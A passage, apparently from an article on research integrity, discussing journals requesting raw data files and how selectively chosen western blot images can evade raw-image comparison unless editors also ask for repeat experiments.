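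Journals could deal with part of this by asking for the earliest file the instrument can export and a description of any automatic processing. Miyakawa recommends that experts in each field agree on what counts as raw data.

Readers can't learn how the authors chose an image by comparing it with its raw file. A senior researcher told Jones that the western blot in a paper is often one that the authors "spent three months getting", and isn't typical of their results. If nine of ten blots showed the faint band, the authors could publish the tenth unaltered, and subtracting the raw image from the published one would reveal no changes. An editor would have to ask for the repeat experiments as well as the raw file to discover the other nine.
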